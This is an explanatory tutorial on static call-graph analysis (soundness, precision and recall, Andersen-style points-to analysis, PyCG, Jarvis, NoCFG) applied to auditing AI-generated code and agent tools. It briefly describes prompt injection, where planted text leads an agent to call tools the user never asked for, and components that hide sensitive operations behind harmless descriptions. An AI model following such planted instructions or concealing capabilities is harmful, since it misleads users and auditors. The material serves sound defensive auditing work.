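# Static analysis of AI-generated code and agent tools: finding which functions they may call

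## What does it mean to list the functions a program may call?

Static analysis means drawing conclusions about a program's behaviour from its text, without running it. Programmers use it to find type errors, dead code and security holes, and much of that work depends on knowing which functions the program may call. A function is a named piece of code that other code can run, and a call site is a place in the code that calls one. If `send_email` is missing from a complete list of the functions a program may call, an auditor can conclude that the program will not send email through that function on any input. The auditor can't conclude this from a list that might have gaps.

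Analysts usually get the list from a call graph, which has a node for each function and an edge from one function to another if the first may call the second. A reachable function is one that can be found by following edges from the program's entry point (the place where a run begins).

The question matters more now that companies ship so much AI-generated code. Anthropic told the US securities regulator that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define "contribution" and that the figure comes from internal records without outside verification. Google says 75% of its new code is AI-generated, up from 25% in October 2024, according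 to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

AI systems also run code. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this definition. A tool is a function that the agent can request. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, ordinary software runs the function, and the result goes into the text that the model reads next. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing and calling tools. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load.

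Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Christodorescu and colleagues compare it to a program that loads new code while it runs, and they note that tool descriptions and skills legitimately steer agents in the same way. An auditor therefore learns little from what the user wanted or how well the model usually behaves. It is safer to ask which functions any text could lead the agent to call.

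### Three bodies of code

Someone who claims to have analysed "the agent" may mean any of three things.

The program may be code that an AI wrote, including snippets, the short programs that an agent writes and runs during a task. Once the code is in a file, static analysis works on it the same way as on code that a person wrote.

The program may be an agent program, which is the source code that connects a language model to tools, prompts and memory, usually through a framework (a library that supplies the common machinery). *AgentFlow* (2026) describes such programs as a mixture of conventional code and rules that the framework adds. For example, a decorator, which is a tag above a function definition, can turn the function into a tool. An agent program's most important calls may not appear in its own code. It may have no line that reads `send_email(...)`. Instead, it has a list of tools,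 and a general-purpose line inside the framework runs whichever tool the model has named.

The list may instead cover functions called by the tools' own code, which runs after the model has chosen a tool. A function named `search_web` presumably searches the web, but its body might also contain a sensitive operation, meaning a call with an effect an auditor cares about, such as running a command, writing a file or sending data. *ACaM* (2026), a system for analysing agent components before deployment, assumes an adversary who hides what a component can do behind a harmless description.

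Configuration files complicate this division a little because they can determine which tools an agent has. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) ask in *Agent Audit* whether a developer should inspect the model, the tool code, the deployment configuration or all three. They trace many security failures to the software around the model, including MCP settings that expose too much of the file system. For listing calls, such settings belong with the agent program.

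One task can produce three different lists of functions, depending on which code is analyzed. A snippet may call only `search_web`, while the agent program that ran it also offers `send_email`. The code of `search_web` may in turn call `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts other programs. A list that is correct for one of these pieces of code can be badly wrong for another.

A list of the functions a program may call does not show whether the program is secure. *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, a 2026 study of agent programs, describes three tools that all contain the same command-execution operation but have different security implications. The study distinguishes them by what each operation depends on and the security context around it. An auditor can use the list to find the relevant calls, but still has to examine them.

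The lack of a fixed program seems to be a problem for analysing an agent as a whole, but less so for analysing its parts. Christodorescu and colleagues say that an agent in effect writes many programs as it goes, so no fixed one exists beforehand. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, likewise find the agent's "program" scattered across prompts, tools, memories and workflows, some of which the agent may rewrite along the way. However, a snippet does not change between the time the agent finishes writing it and the time it runs, and a tool's source file stays the same until somebody edits it. Barke and Murali themselves recommend static checks before deployment, to find out whether the setup permits a bad run rather than to predict any particular run.

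### Reading the program and running it

Instead of reading a program, one can run it and record the functions it calls. The program can certainly call every function in that record, a guarantee that most static analyses can't give for the functions they list. But the record covers only the paths those runs took. A function that the program calls only on the last day of the month, or only when a particular file exists, is recorded only if a tester happened to hit that case. Agents make this problem worse because the same model can give different outputs for the same prompt, so repeating a test on identical input may take a different path.

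Let $T$ be the set of functions that some run of the program could call, $D$ the set that testers have observed in actual runs, and $S$ the set that a static analysis reports. More runs can add functions to $D$, but $D \subseteq T$ always holds. The analysis is *sound* if $T \subseteq S$, meaning that it reports every function that some run could call. A sound analysis may also report functions that no run could call.

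Two fractions measure how far a list is off:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}.$$

Precision is the share of reported calls that are real, and recall is the share of real calls that the analysis reports. A sound analysis has 100% recall by definition.

Suppose a program could call 10 functions. Analysis A reports 12 functions, including 9 of those 10, so its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%. Analysis B reports 40 functions, including all 10, so its precision is 25% and its recall is 100%. A is probably better for a programmer exploring unfamiliar code. But an auditor who wants to rule out calls to a function such as `send_email` needs B, because that function might be the one A missed.

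Nobody has $T$ for a program of any size, so researchers often score a static list against $D$, the calls they saw in runs. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) does this for Android apps and notes that the recorded call graphs are incomplete because the runs cover only part of each app. In the example, if the tests exercised 6 of the 10 functions and A's list contains all 6, A's measured recall is 100%, though A is still unsound. Its measured precision drops to 6/12, or 50%, because the tests never reached three functions that A had reported correctly. Scoring against $D$ can understate precision but never overstate it, because a correct report may be counted as false but a false one is never counted as correct. Measured recall can be too high or too low, and a perfect score does not establish soundness.

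A single call observed during a run but missing from the static list shows that the list is incomplete. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (2026) describes CGRizz, a system that collects calls that occurred during execution but have no edge in the static graph, then has a language-model agent suggest which program pattern the analysis failed to model.

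Zhang and colleagues tested their scanner on 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40, missed 2 and raised 6 false alarms, so its precision was 40/46, about 87%, and its recall was 40/42, about 95%. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10 of the 42 and raised no false alarms, which gives it 100% precision and 24% recall. These figures count vulnerabilities rather than calls, and the benchmark is small and was made by the scanner's own developers. The paper reports a recall of 29.7% for Bandit, another scanner, but this is 11 out of 37 vulnerabilities; out of all 42, it would be 26.2%.

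### Why no analysis is exact

One might hope that a good enough analysis would report exactly $T$ for every program, with nothing missing and nothing extra. Here is a program that shows the difficulty:

```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
send_email("found one")
```

The loop checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove or refute since 1742, is that no such number exists. So the program calls `send_email` if and only if the conjecture is false. An analysis that gave exact answers for every program would therefore determine whether the conjecture is true.

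The general argument has the same shape. Take any program `P`, with its input fixed, that never calls the function `f`. Append a call to `f`:

```python
P()
f()
```

The new program calls `f` exactly when `P` halts, meaning that `P` eventually finishes. (If `P` might crash or quit early, it can be wrapped so that the next line still runs.) An exact analysis of which functions a program may call would therefore decide, for every `P`, whether `P` halts.

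No program can correctly tell, from the text of any program, whether that program halts. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a program called `halts` could do this. A programmer could then write a second program that applies `halts` to its own text and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if `halts` says it will halt and stopping if `halts` says it will run forever. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist, and neither can the exact analysis.

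The theorem rules out one method that is exactly right about every program. It does not make any particular program hard to analyze, and for many programs a person can work out the exact list in a minute. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could run a program until it either stopped or repeated a state, but one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states, which is far too many for this to be practical.

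The theorem rules out an exact list for every program, but not a sound one. A list of every function on the machine is sound but useless, so the difficulty is keeping the list both sound and short enough to use. In practice, analyses fall short even of soundness. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* describes soundness for all possible programs as rarely achievable.

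### What remains possible

An analysis can over-approximate, which means including every call it cannot rule out. It would treat the loop in the Goldbach program as one that might end, and so put `send_email` on the list. Over-approximating leads to false alarms. Barke and Murali apply the idea to an agent that handles refunds. Their analysis over-approximates the states the agent could get into, and flags any path on which the agent can issue a refund before anyone has established that the shop received the returned item. A warning means that the setup allows such a run, even if none has happened.

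Under-approximation instead lists only calls for which there is evidence, such as an input that triggers them. This suits someone hunting for bugs, who wants every report to be worth reading. It cannot support the auditor's conclusion that the program never calls a certain function, since the program may still call functions missing from the list.

A third option is to mark a call site as an unresolved call, one whose possible targets the analysis cannot bound, and leave it to a human reviewer or a sandbox (an environment that limits what running code can touch). Some analyses also exclude whole classes of program. *ACaM* excludes code that modifies itself after deployment, components whose source is unavailable, and code that defeats the analysis through obfuscation, reflection (looking up parts of a program by name while it runs) or construction at run time. People reading the output for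 a particular program will see its unresolved calls, but they will miss an exclusion stated only in the documentation unless they read that too.

Finally, one can change the language instead of the analysis. If a language does not let programs store functions in variables or tables, or run text as code, then each call site names its target and a sound list is easy to get. The list may still be too long, because a call can depend on a condition that is never true. The restrictions also rule out some constructions that human programmers and AI models commonly use.

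### A running example

Suppose an agent has three tools, `read_file`, `search_web` and `send_email`. A user asks it about some topic, and the agent writes this snippet, in which `topic` holds the user's text:

```python
def summarise(topic):
    return read_file(topic + ".txt")[:500]

actions = {"find": search_web, "keep": summarise}
choice = "find"
actions[choice](topic)
```

When called, `summarise` reads a file and returns its first 500 characters. The table `actions` pairs two words with two functions but doesn't call them. In Python, a function runs when brackets with its arguments follow it, and `search_web` has none after it in the table. The last line looks up the function stored under `choice` and calls it. `send_email` does not appear in the snippet.

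A person reading the snippet can see that `choice` is always `"find"`, so `search_web` runs, but `summarise` and therefore `read_file` do not. The exact list of tools that may run is `search_web` alone. This ignores what the tools' own code does, such as whether `search_web` itself sends anything. A list of `search_web` and `read_file` is sound, with a precision of 50%. A list of all three tools is also sound, but its precision is 33% and it doesn't exclude `send_email`. The crudest method, searching the text for a tool's name followed by an opening bracket, finds only `read_file`, so its precision and recall are both zero.

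If we change one line so that `choice` comes from a web page instead of being the fixed word `"find"`, either tool in the table could run. The list of two tools, which was too long for the original program, is then exactly right.

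## How is a call graph built?

To find which functions a program may call, an analysis tool usually builds a syntax tree from the source code, then a control-flow graph for each function, and then a call graph. Finally, it follows the call graph's edges from the entry point.

### From text to reachable functions

A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of each statement nest. The last line of the running example, `actions[choice](topic)`, becomes a call node with two parts below it, the lookup in `actions` that gives the function to call and the argument `topic`. The tree separates calls from mentions, so it has no node for a `read_file(` that appears in a comment. The snippet has two call nodes, one for `read_file(...)` inside `summarise` and one for the last line.

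A control-flow graph adds order. Its nodes are statements, and an edge from one statement to another means that the program may run them one straight after the other. An `if` has two outgoing edges whose paths usually meet again further down, and a loop has an edge leading back to its start. A tool can use the graph to find code that never runs, such as a statement after a `return`, and to work out which assignments can come before a given call. Here is a case where that matters:

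```python
act = search_web
act(topic)
act = send_email
```

A *flow-sensitive* analysis follows the control-flow graph and records what each variable may hold at each point in the program, so it finds that `act` holds `search_web` on the second line. A *flow-insensitive* analysis keeps one record per variable for the whole program. It finds that `act` may hold either function, so it reports a call to `send_email` that never happens.

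Flow-insensitive analysis is cheaper, though. Andersen (1994), in *Program Analysis and Specialization for the C Programming Language*, chose it partly because separate records can take up too much storage, and partly because most C programs consist of small functions, where he thought the loss would be minor. He also describes a trick that recovers some of the precision: give the variable a new name each time the program assigns to it. With `act1` on the first two lines and `act2` on the third, even a flow-insensitive analysis gets the example right. (The trick fails when a C program changes a variable through a pointer, because the assignment then doesn't mention the variable.)

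To build the call graph, the tool works out which functions may run at each call site and adds an edge from the function containing the call to each of them. `summarise` calls `read_file` by name, so the graph gets an edge from `summarise` to `read_file`. The last line of the snippet is outside any function, and tools treat such top-level code in a file as a function. The edges from that top-level function depend on what the lookup in `actions` returns.

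The reachable set then takes very little work. If $E$ is the set of edges, start with $R_0 = \{\text{entry point}\}$ and compute

$$R_{i+1} = R_i \cup \{\, g : (f, g) \in E \text{ for some } f \in R_i \,\}$$

until the set stops growing. The edge from `summarise` to `read_file` doesn't put `read_file` on the list unless something reachable calls `summarise`. So for this snippet everything turns on the last line.

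### Using types to narrow the choice

In many languages programmers declare a type for each variable, and the declarations already rule out most targets. Take this program, in a slightly simplified Java:

```java
abstract class Sink         { abstract void put(String s); }
class FileSink extends Sink { void put(String s) { writeFile(s); } }
class MailSink extends Sink { void put(String s) { sendEmail(s); } }

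void save(Sink out) { out.put("done"); }
void main()         { save(new FileSink()); }
```

A class is a template for objects. `FileSink` and `MailSink` are subclasses of `Sink`, so the variable `out` may hold an object of either class. Each class has its own version of `put`, and the object in `out` determines which version `out.put("done")` runs.

*Class hierarchy analysis* uses only the declarations. *Optimization of Object-Oriented Programs Using Static Class Hierarchy Analysis*, by Dean, Grove and Chambers, examines the program's complete inheritance graph, which records which class extends which. In the example, the declared type of `out` is `Sink`, and two classes below `Sink` have a version of `put`, so the analysis reports two targets and `sendEmail` is on the list. Dean and his co-authors wanted to make programs faster, since a compiler can replace the lookup with a direct call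 if only one target is left.

*Rapid type analysis* also checks which classes the program creates objects of. The example contains `new FileSink()` but no `new MailSink()`, so the method reports one target, `FileSink.put`, and `sendEmail` drops off the list. It builds up a set $R$ of reachable functions and a set $C$ of created classes at the same time, using these rules:

- `main` is in $R$, and so is every function that a function in $R$ calls directly by name.
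- If a function in $R$ contains `new K`, then `K` is in $C$.
- If a function in $R$ contains `x.m()`, and $C$ contains a class `K` that fits the declared type of `x`, then `K`'s version of `m` is in $R$.

In the example, $R$ starts with `main`, which adds `FileSink` to $C$ and `save` to $R$. Then `save` adds `FileSink.put` to $R$, which adds `writeFile`, and after that neither set changes. *Fast static analysis of C++ virtual function calls* (Bacon and Sweeney, 1996) compared three methods on seven C++ programs of 5,000 to 20,000 lines each. Rapid type analysis was the most precise and resolved 71% of virtual function calls on average.

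Rapid type analysis keeps a single set of created classes for the whole program, so it can report targets that a call never reaches. If another reachable part of the program creates a `MailSink` but never passes it to `save`, the analysis again reports two targets. To determine that `out` still holds only a `FileSink`, a tool needs *points-to analysis*, which computes the functions or objects that each variable may hold.

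Points-to analysis takes longer than rapid type analysis. GraalVM Native Image, a Java compiler, uses points-to analysis to leave unreachable code out of the finished program. *Comparing Rapid Type Analysis with Points-To Analysis in GraalVM Native Image* (2023) reports that the analysis takes 159 seconds for the web application Spring Petclinic, which is a long wait for a developer who compiles often. The paper tries rapid type analysis to reduce that time.

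Python leaves fewer methods to choose from, because programmers don't have to declare types and a variable can hold a function. Neither class-based method helps with `actions[choice](topic)`.

### A circular problem

Calls through variables create a circularity. To find out which functions a call may run, the tool needs to know what the variable may hold. But what the variable may hold depends on which functions run, because functions assign to variables, receive arguments and return values. Here is about the smallest example:

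```python
def arm(message):
    global act
    act = send_email

act = arm
act("hello")
act("hello")
```

The line `global act` makes the assignment inside `arm` change the outer variable. The first `act("hello")` runs `arm`, which stores `send_email` in `act`, so the second one sends an email. To finish the call graph, a tool needs the points-to set of `act`, which in turn depends on whether anything calls `arm`.

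The way out is to start with empty sets and apply all the rules repeatedly until nothing changes:

1. The line `act = arm` puts `arm` in the set for `act`.
2. The calls may therefore run `arm`, so its body counts, and `send_email` joins the set.
3. The calls may run either function. Applying the rules again adds nothing.

The result is a *fixed point*, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged. The process must end because the sets only grow and a program has finitely many functions to put in them. *NoCFG* (Abadi, Shemer and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to prove that its call-graph tool terminates. The tool discards the control-flow graph. It removes `if`s and loops, keeps the assignments, calls and returns, and processes these repeatedly until the sets stop changing, which makes up for the lost order. The paper claims that the method is sound, but in the looser sense common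 in the field, which leaves out some edge cases of the language.

A rule required every item in the final sets, but the sets are incomplete until the process ends. A tool that ran out of time after round 1 above would leave `send_email` off the list.

### Andersen's constraints

Andersen's thesis gives the standard version of points-to analysis. It turns each statement into an *inclusion constraint*, a requirement that one set contain another. He wrote his rules for C, where programs get at stored values through pointers. Here are the same ideas in Python terms, with $pt(x)$ for the set of things that `x` may hold:

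| Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| `x = f`, where `f` is a function | $f \in pt(x)$ |
| `x = y`, where `y` is a variable | $pt(y) \subseteq pt(x)$ |
| `t[k] = y` | $pt(y) \subseteq pt(o[\,])$ for every table $o \in pt(t)$ |
| `x = t[k]` | $pt(o[\,]) \subseteq pt(x)$ for every table $o \in pt(t)$ |
| `x = g(a)` | $pt(a) \subseteq pt(h.\text{param})$ and $pt(h.\text{ret}) \subseteq pt(x)$ for every function $h \in pt(g)$ |

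Here $o[\,]$ stands for everything in the table $o$, whatever its key, and $h.\text{param}$ and $h.\text{ret}$ stand for the parameter and return value of $h$.

The row for calls is circular because its constraints depend on which functions are in $pt(g)$, and the solver doesn't know that beforehand. Andersen's solver therefore adds these constraints as it goes. When a new function appears in the set at a call site, the solver adds the constraints that link that function's parameters and return value to the call. Andersen proves that the constraints always have a smallest solution and that any solution is safe, meaning that each set includes everything its variable may hold in any run. The proof assumes, among other things, that no outside code changes the analysed program's global pointers.

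The running time is at worst cubic in the size of the program, according to *Pointer Analysis*, course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Roughly, $N$ variables and $N$ functions give up to $N^2$ facts of the form "$x$ may hold $f$", and each fact may have to pass through up to $N$ inclusions, so the analysis takes up to $N^3$ steps. Doubling the size of the program therefore multiplies the worst-case time by eight.

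Typical programs are much easier to analyze than that. Andersen's implementation took 3.3 seconds to solve the constraints for a program of about 5,000 lines, on a workstation with 64 megabytes of memory, though he warns that none of his test programs used pointers heavily. A later thesis, also titled *Pointer analysis*, presents solving algorithms that run more than four times as fast as the previous best and use a seventh of the memory.

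### Solving the running example

These are the lines that matter:

```python
actions = {"find": search_web, "keep": summarise}
choice = "find"
actions[choice](topic)
```

Without reading the code, an analysis can only list all three of the agent's tools.

Now apply the constraints. Write $d$ for the table and $c$ for whatever the last line calls. The first line gives

$$d \in pt(actions), \qquad \text{search\_web} \in pt(d[\,]), \qquad \text{summarise} \in pt(d[\,]).$$

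The lookup on the last line gives $pt(o[\,]) \subseteq pt(c)$ for every $o$ in $pt(actions)$. The only such $o$ is $d$, so

$$pt(c) = \{\text{search\_web}, \text{summarise}\}.$$

The last line may therefore run `summarise`, whose body calls `read_file`. No rule adds `send_email` to any set. The reachable functions are `search_web`, `summarise` and `read_file`, and since `summarise` isn't a tool, the only reachable tools are `search_web` and `read_file`.

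The false report of `read_file` comes from $d[\,]$, which mixes up everything in the table. Andersen merges the entries of a C array in just this way. But for a C struct, which is a record whose fields have names, he keeps a separate set for each field name. A Python table with fixed words as keys looks more like a struct, so we can give each key its own set:

$$pt(d[\text{"find"}]) = \{\text{search\_web}\}, \qquad pt(d[\text{"keep"}]) = \{\text{summarise}\}.$$

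We also have to track strings, which gives $pt(choice) = \{\text{"find"}\}$. The lookup then uses only the sets for keys that `choice` may hold, so $pt(c) = \{\text{search\_web}\}$. Nothing calls `summarise`, `read_file` is no longer reachable, and the list contains only `search_web`, which is exact.

If `choice` comes from a web page, the analysis can't tell which strings it may hold, so it has to include every key's set in the result of the lookup. Assignments with unknown keys lose even more precision. If the program contains `actions[word] = send_email` and `word` could be anything, the analysis has to add `send_email` to the set for every key. Andersen's analysis uses a special value, `Unknown`, for a pointer that may point anywhere. When a program may write through such a pointer, his solver stops and prints a worst-case message, because the write could have changed any pointer in the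 program.

Tracking keys therefore helps only when the tool can work out the strings. Abadi and colleagues use the same idea for `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Their tool keeps the values of strings written in the source, so it can resolve common uses of `getattr`.

### Telling one call from another

The constraints have another source of false reports, which is that each function has only one set for its parameter, however many places call it:

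```python
def same(f):
    return f

a = same(search_web)
b = same(send_email)
a(topic)
```

The two calls put both tools into $pt(same.\text{param})$. Both tools then flow through the return value into $pt(a)$, so the analysis reports that the last line may send an email. In effect, the analysis lets a value enter `same` through one call and leave through another, which can't happen in any run.

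A *context-sensitive* analysis treats `same` separately for each place that calls it. The simplest way is to copy the function for every call and analyse the copies as usual. That gives $pt(a) = \{\text{search\_web}\}$.

The number of copies can grow too quickly. In one of Andersen's examples, `main` calls a function twice and that function calls another twice, which makes four copies of the innermost function. With $n$ such levels there are $2^n$ copies, so 20 levels give more than a million. A function that calls itself would need infinitely many, so every tool has to merge some calls. Many tools distinguish calls only by the last one or two call sites leading to the function.

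Andersen writes each constraint once instead of copying it. Each constraint covers a list of sets, with one entry for every copy of the function and one more that summarises them all. This keeps the number of constraints down, but each takes longer to process. His analysis uses only the summary entry for calls through a function pointer, such as `actions[choice](topic)`, so those calls don't benefit from the separate entries. He notes that many copies are wasted because a function often gets the same kind of arguments wherever the program calls it, and that ideally a tool would copy only the functions that benefit.

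### PyCG

*PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool of the same name that builds call graphs for Python. The tool is flow-insensitive and context-insensitive, and works much like the constraint solver above.

PyCG first rewrites the program in a small language with about a dozen kinds of expression, such as assignments, calls, returns and imports. A lookup `x["key"]` becomes an attribute access `x.key`, so each key gets its own entry. PyCG then goes through every expression and updates its records. A scope tree records which definitions sit inside which others, so that PyCG can find the right definition of a name such as `topic` when a program has several. A class hierarchy lists each class's parents in order, because if two parents have a method of the same name, Python uses the first parent's. PyCG also keeps track of which part of the program it is in.

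The main record is the assignment graph, which holds the points-to information. Each edge runs from a variable to something it may hold. An assignment adds an edge from the left-hand side to the right-hand side. A call adds an edge from each parameter to the matching argument. A `return` adds an edge from `ret`, an invented variable that stands for the function's result, to the returned value.

Salis and colleagues illustrate this with a small encryption program. A method `apply` takes a message and a function `func`, and calls `func` on the message. The program passes it `encrypt` in one place and `decrypt` in another, so the assignment graph gets edges from `func` to both. PyCG repeats its pass over the program until the records stop changing. In a final pass, it searches the assignment graph from the variable at each call site and adds a call-graph edge to every function it finds. In the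 example, it adds edges from `apply` to `encrypt` and `decrypt`.

PyCG distinguishes attributes that share a name by where the program defines them. Some earlier tools for JavaScript grouped all attributes with the same name together, so if two unrelated classes each had a method `func`, a call to one counted as a possible call to both.

The final pass covers all the code, including functions that nothing calls. The graph for the running example therefore has the edge from `summarise` to `read_file` whether or not anything calls `summarise`, and a user who wants the list of tools must then compute which functions are reachable. The paper's rule for tables, as stated, covers only keys written out in the lookup. To resolve `actions[choice]`, an analyser must also track the string `"find"` from the assignment to the lookup.

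PyCG isn't sound, and Salis and colleagues don't claim that it is. They promise to follow both branches of an `if`, which can only add false reports. But PyCG ignores `eval`, which runs text as code, and the effects of `getattr`. It doesn't resolve methods of built-in types, such as a list's `append`. If it doesn't have the source of a function, it adds an edge to that function but none out of it. (The paper describes an analysis as "complete" if everything it reports is true, so a complete call graph in this sense may still have missing calls.)

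### What Jarvis changed

PyCG scales poorly when it analyzes a program together with its libraries. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *JARVIS*, ran it on six Python applications that each exceeded 100,000 lines with libraries included. Four runs passed the 24-hour limit and two crashed, so none reached a fixed point. After the third round, fewer than 10% of the relations in the assignment graph were still changing, and they suggest that most of the computation may be unnecessary. An auditor can't assume this, because one late change may add `send_email` to the call graph.

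Huang and colleagues' own tool, Jarvis, starts from an entry function and analyses another function only when it finds a call to it, adding the edge to the call graph at that point. It therefore skips code that the entry function never reaches. With the application's own functions as entry points, Jarvis took 8.16 seconds on average for the six applications and their libraries. When the researchers made it analyse every function, as PyCG does, it took about 301 seconds, compared with about 503 for a single round of PyCG.

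Jarvis also gives each function its own record of what variables may hold, instead of PyCG's single graph, and it follows the control-flow graph. Where paths split, it copies the record for each branch, and where they meet again, it merges the copies. An assignment replaces what the variable held before (a *strong update*). At a call, Jarvis uses its information about the arguments to analyse the called function, then brings any changes back to the caller. If it has already analysed the function with the same argument information, it reuses the result. It analyses calls with different arguments separately, which also provides some context sensitivity.

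Huang and colleagues show the difference on code from a program that monitors a computer's resources. A shared variable, `Base.collector`, holds the class `Proc`, `Cpu` or `Mem` at different times. The function `process` sets the variable to `Cpu`, calls that class's `redo` method, and only later sets the variable to `Mem`. PyCG keeps a single set of possible values for the variable, so it reports that `process` may call all three versions of `redo`. Jarvis correctly reports only `Cpu.redo`.

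Strong updates need care around loops:

```python
act = search_web
for t in topics:
    act(t)
    act = send_email
```

On the loop's first pass, `act(t)` searches the web, and on every later pass it sends an email. To detect the email call, a flow-sensitive analysis has to carry its record from the end of the loop back to the start and analyze the body again. Huang and colleagues claim strong updates only for code without loops. Their published algorithm visits each expression in a function once, so it's unclear how it would find the call to `send_email`.

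Huang and colleagues say that Jarvis also misses functions kept in lists, tuples and dictionaries, because it doesn't record what those structures hold. This seems inconsistent with their own small tests, where Jarvis missed no calls in the dictionary category. If the stated limit applies to `actions`, Jarvis would find no target for the last line of the running example and would report no tools, although the snippet always runs `search_web`.

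## How much do call graphs miss in dynamic code?

The table `actions` in the running example is fairly easy to analyze because the snippet contains all its keys and functions. In Python and JavaScript, the function that a program calls, loads or replaces can also be determined at runtime. A tool can miss those calls no matter how carefully it solves its constraints.

### Features that hide a call's target

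A program can compute a function's name and then use that name to fetch the function. In Python, it can do this with `getattr`, which accepts any string as the name, including one the program has just downloaded. JavaScript programs often do the same with `x[p]`, which fetches whatever the object `x` holds under the string `p`.

The computed name may be in a library rather than in the code that makes the call. *Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* (Laursen, Xu and Møller, 2024) gives the example of Express, a JavaScript library for web servers. Applications that use Express call `app.get(...)`, but Express never defines `get` by name. A loop stores a function under each word in a list that includes "get", "post" and "put", and a second library copies those functions onto `app`. A tool that can't follow the loop finds no target for `app.get`.

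If a program uses `eval` to run text from a file, the names of the functions that the text calls may appear nowhere in the program.

Dynamic imports can also make a call graph miss whole files. Python's `importlib.import_module(name)` loads whichever module has the given name. If the analysis tool can't determine the value of `name`, it may leave out every function in that module, and there may be hundreds.

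A program can also replace a function while it runs:

```python
tools.search_web = tools.send_email
tools.search_web(topic)
```

The second line sends an email. Points-to analysis can resolve this call because both names appear in the source code. But if the program uses `setattr(tools, name, tools.send_email)` and `name` could be anything, any later call through `tools` might send an email.

Callbacks are functions that a program passes to a library for the library to call. For example, `sorted(topics, key=summarise)` sorts a list by what `summarise` returns for each item. There are no brackets after `summarise` because `sorted` makes the call internally. In standard Python, `sorted` is native code, which is compiled and has no Python source. A tool that reads only Python therefore needs a hand-written model of each such function, describing what it calls and returns.

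### Dropping the call or reporting everything

Now add two lines to the running example, where `tools` is an object that holds the agent's three tools:

```python
name = open("next.txt").read().strip()
getattr(tools, name)(topic)
```

The first line reads a word from a file using Python's own `open`, not the agent's `read_file`, and the second calls the tool whose name is that word.

An analysis can ignore the new call. It then still lists only `search_web`, so if the file contains `send_email`, the program sends an email using a function that isn't on the list. Or the analysis can assume that the call may run anything in `tools` and list all three.

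Which list is better depends on the file. If the file might contain any of the three names, the long list is exact and the short one has a recall of one third. If it only ever contains `search_web`, the short list is exact and the long one has a precision of one third. The snippet is the same in both cases, so analyzing it alone can't show which list is better.

Even three may be too few. If `tools` is a module that begins with `from subprocess import run`, then `run` is also part of `tools`, and a file containing the word `run` would make the snippet try to start another program.

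Large programs have many such reads and writes. Laursen and colleagues say that analyses which allow for every possible name are too imprecise to handle large JavaScript programs, and that other tools therefore ignore these reads and writes, as PyCG does in Python.

### PyCG and NoCFG

Salis and colleagues measured PyCG on five popular Python packages of fewer than 3,500 lines each. To get correct call graphs for comparison, one of the researchers read the code and made them by hand, which took about ten hours per package. On average, 99.2% of the edges that PyCG reported were real, with every package above 98%. Average recall was 69.9%, ranging from 61.6% to 89.7%, so PyCG missed about three calls in ten. Two older tools had much lower average recall. Pyan had 20.6% on the three packages where it didn't crash, and Depends had 14.4%.

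The team also found 90 edges missing from the hand-made graphs, out of a total of 2,506, by comparing the graphs with the output of the three tools. This check couldn't find missing edges that all three tools had also missed, so PyCG's true recall may be somewhat lower than 69.9%.

Abadi and colleagues prove that their method, NoCFG, is sound, but its measured recall was 89.01%. They ran the test suites of five Python projects and recorded the calls, then gave NoCFG the same tests as entry points. NoCFG found 1,361 of the 1,529 recorded edges. It also reported 157 edges that the runs hadn't recorded, for a precision of 89.66%. Most of the 157 were correct, such as calls that create an error message in a case the tests never reached.

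The proof covers only a simplified language of assignments, calls and returns, so the missed edges don't refute it. Abadi and colleagues attribute those edges to leaving the string tracking for `getattr` out of the version they tested.

### Why 89% isn't better than 70%

These results don't establish that NoCFG finds more calls than PyCG, because the researchers tested the tools on different programs and counted different things. A hand-made graph includes calls on paths that no test takes, which a recording of the tests would miss.

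Suppose a program has 100 call edges and its tests exercise 60 of them. A tool finds 54 of those 60 and 16 of the other 40. Its recall is 90% (54/60) when measured against the calls recorded during the tests, but 70% (70/100) when measured against a complete call graph made by hand.

The precision figures aren't comparable either. NoCFG's 89.66% is a lower bound, like any precision scored against recorded runs, and PyCG's 99.2% is not.

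Huang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, since they scored PyCG and their own tool, Jarvis, on the same six applications. They recorded test runs, then read through the application code and added the calls that the tests had missed. This took six person-months and produced 20,085 call relations. The table shows how much PyCG's score depends on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | PyCG precision | PyCG recall | Jarvis recall |
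|---|---|---|---|
| Five packages, hand-made graphs | 99% | 70% | – |
| Six applications, all application code | 99% | 76% | 82% |
| The same, following calls from entry functions | 100% | 61% | 66% |
| The same, with libraries included | 19% | 48% | 60% |

(The PyCG figures in the last row are for a single round, since PyCG never reached a fixed point on these programs. Jarvis's precision in that row was 35%.)

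In the last two rows, Huang and colleagues compare chains of calls that start at an entry function, so one wrong edge makes everything after it on the chain count as wrong. This is harsh, but it's closer to what an auditor needs. Suppose a tool finds each edge with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and `send_email` is three calls away from the entry point. The chance that `send_email` gets onto the list is then

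$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34.$$

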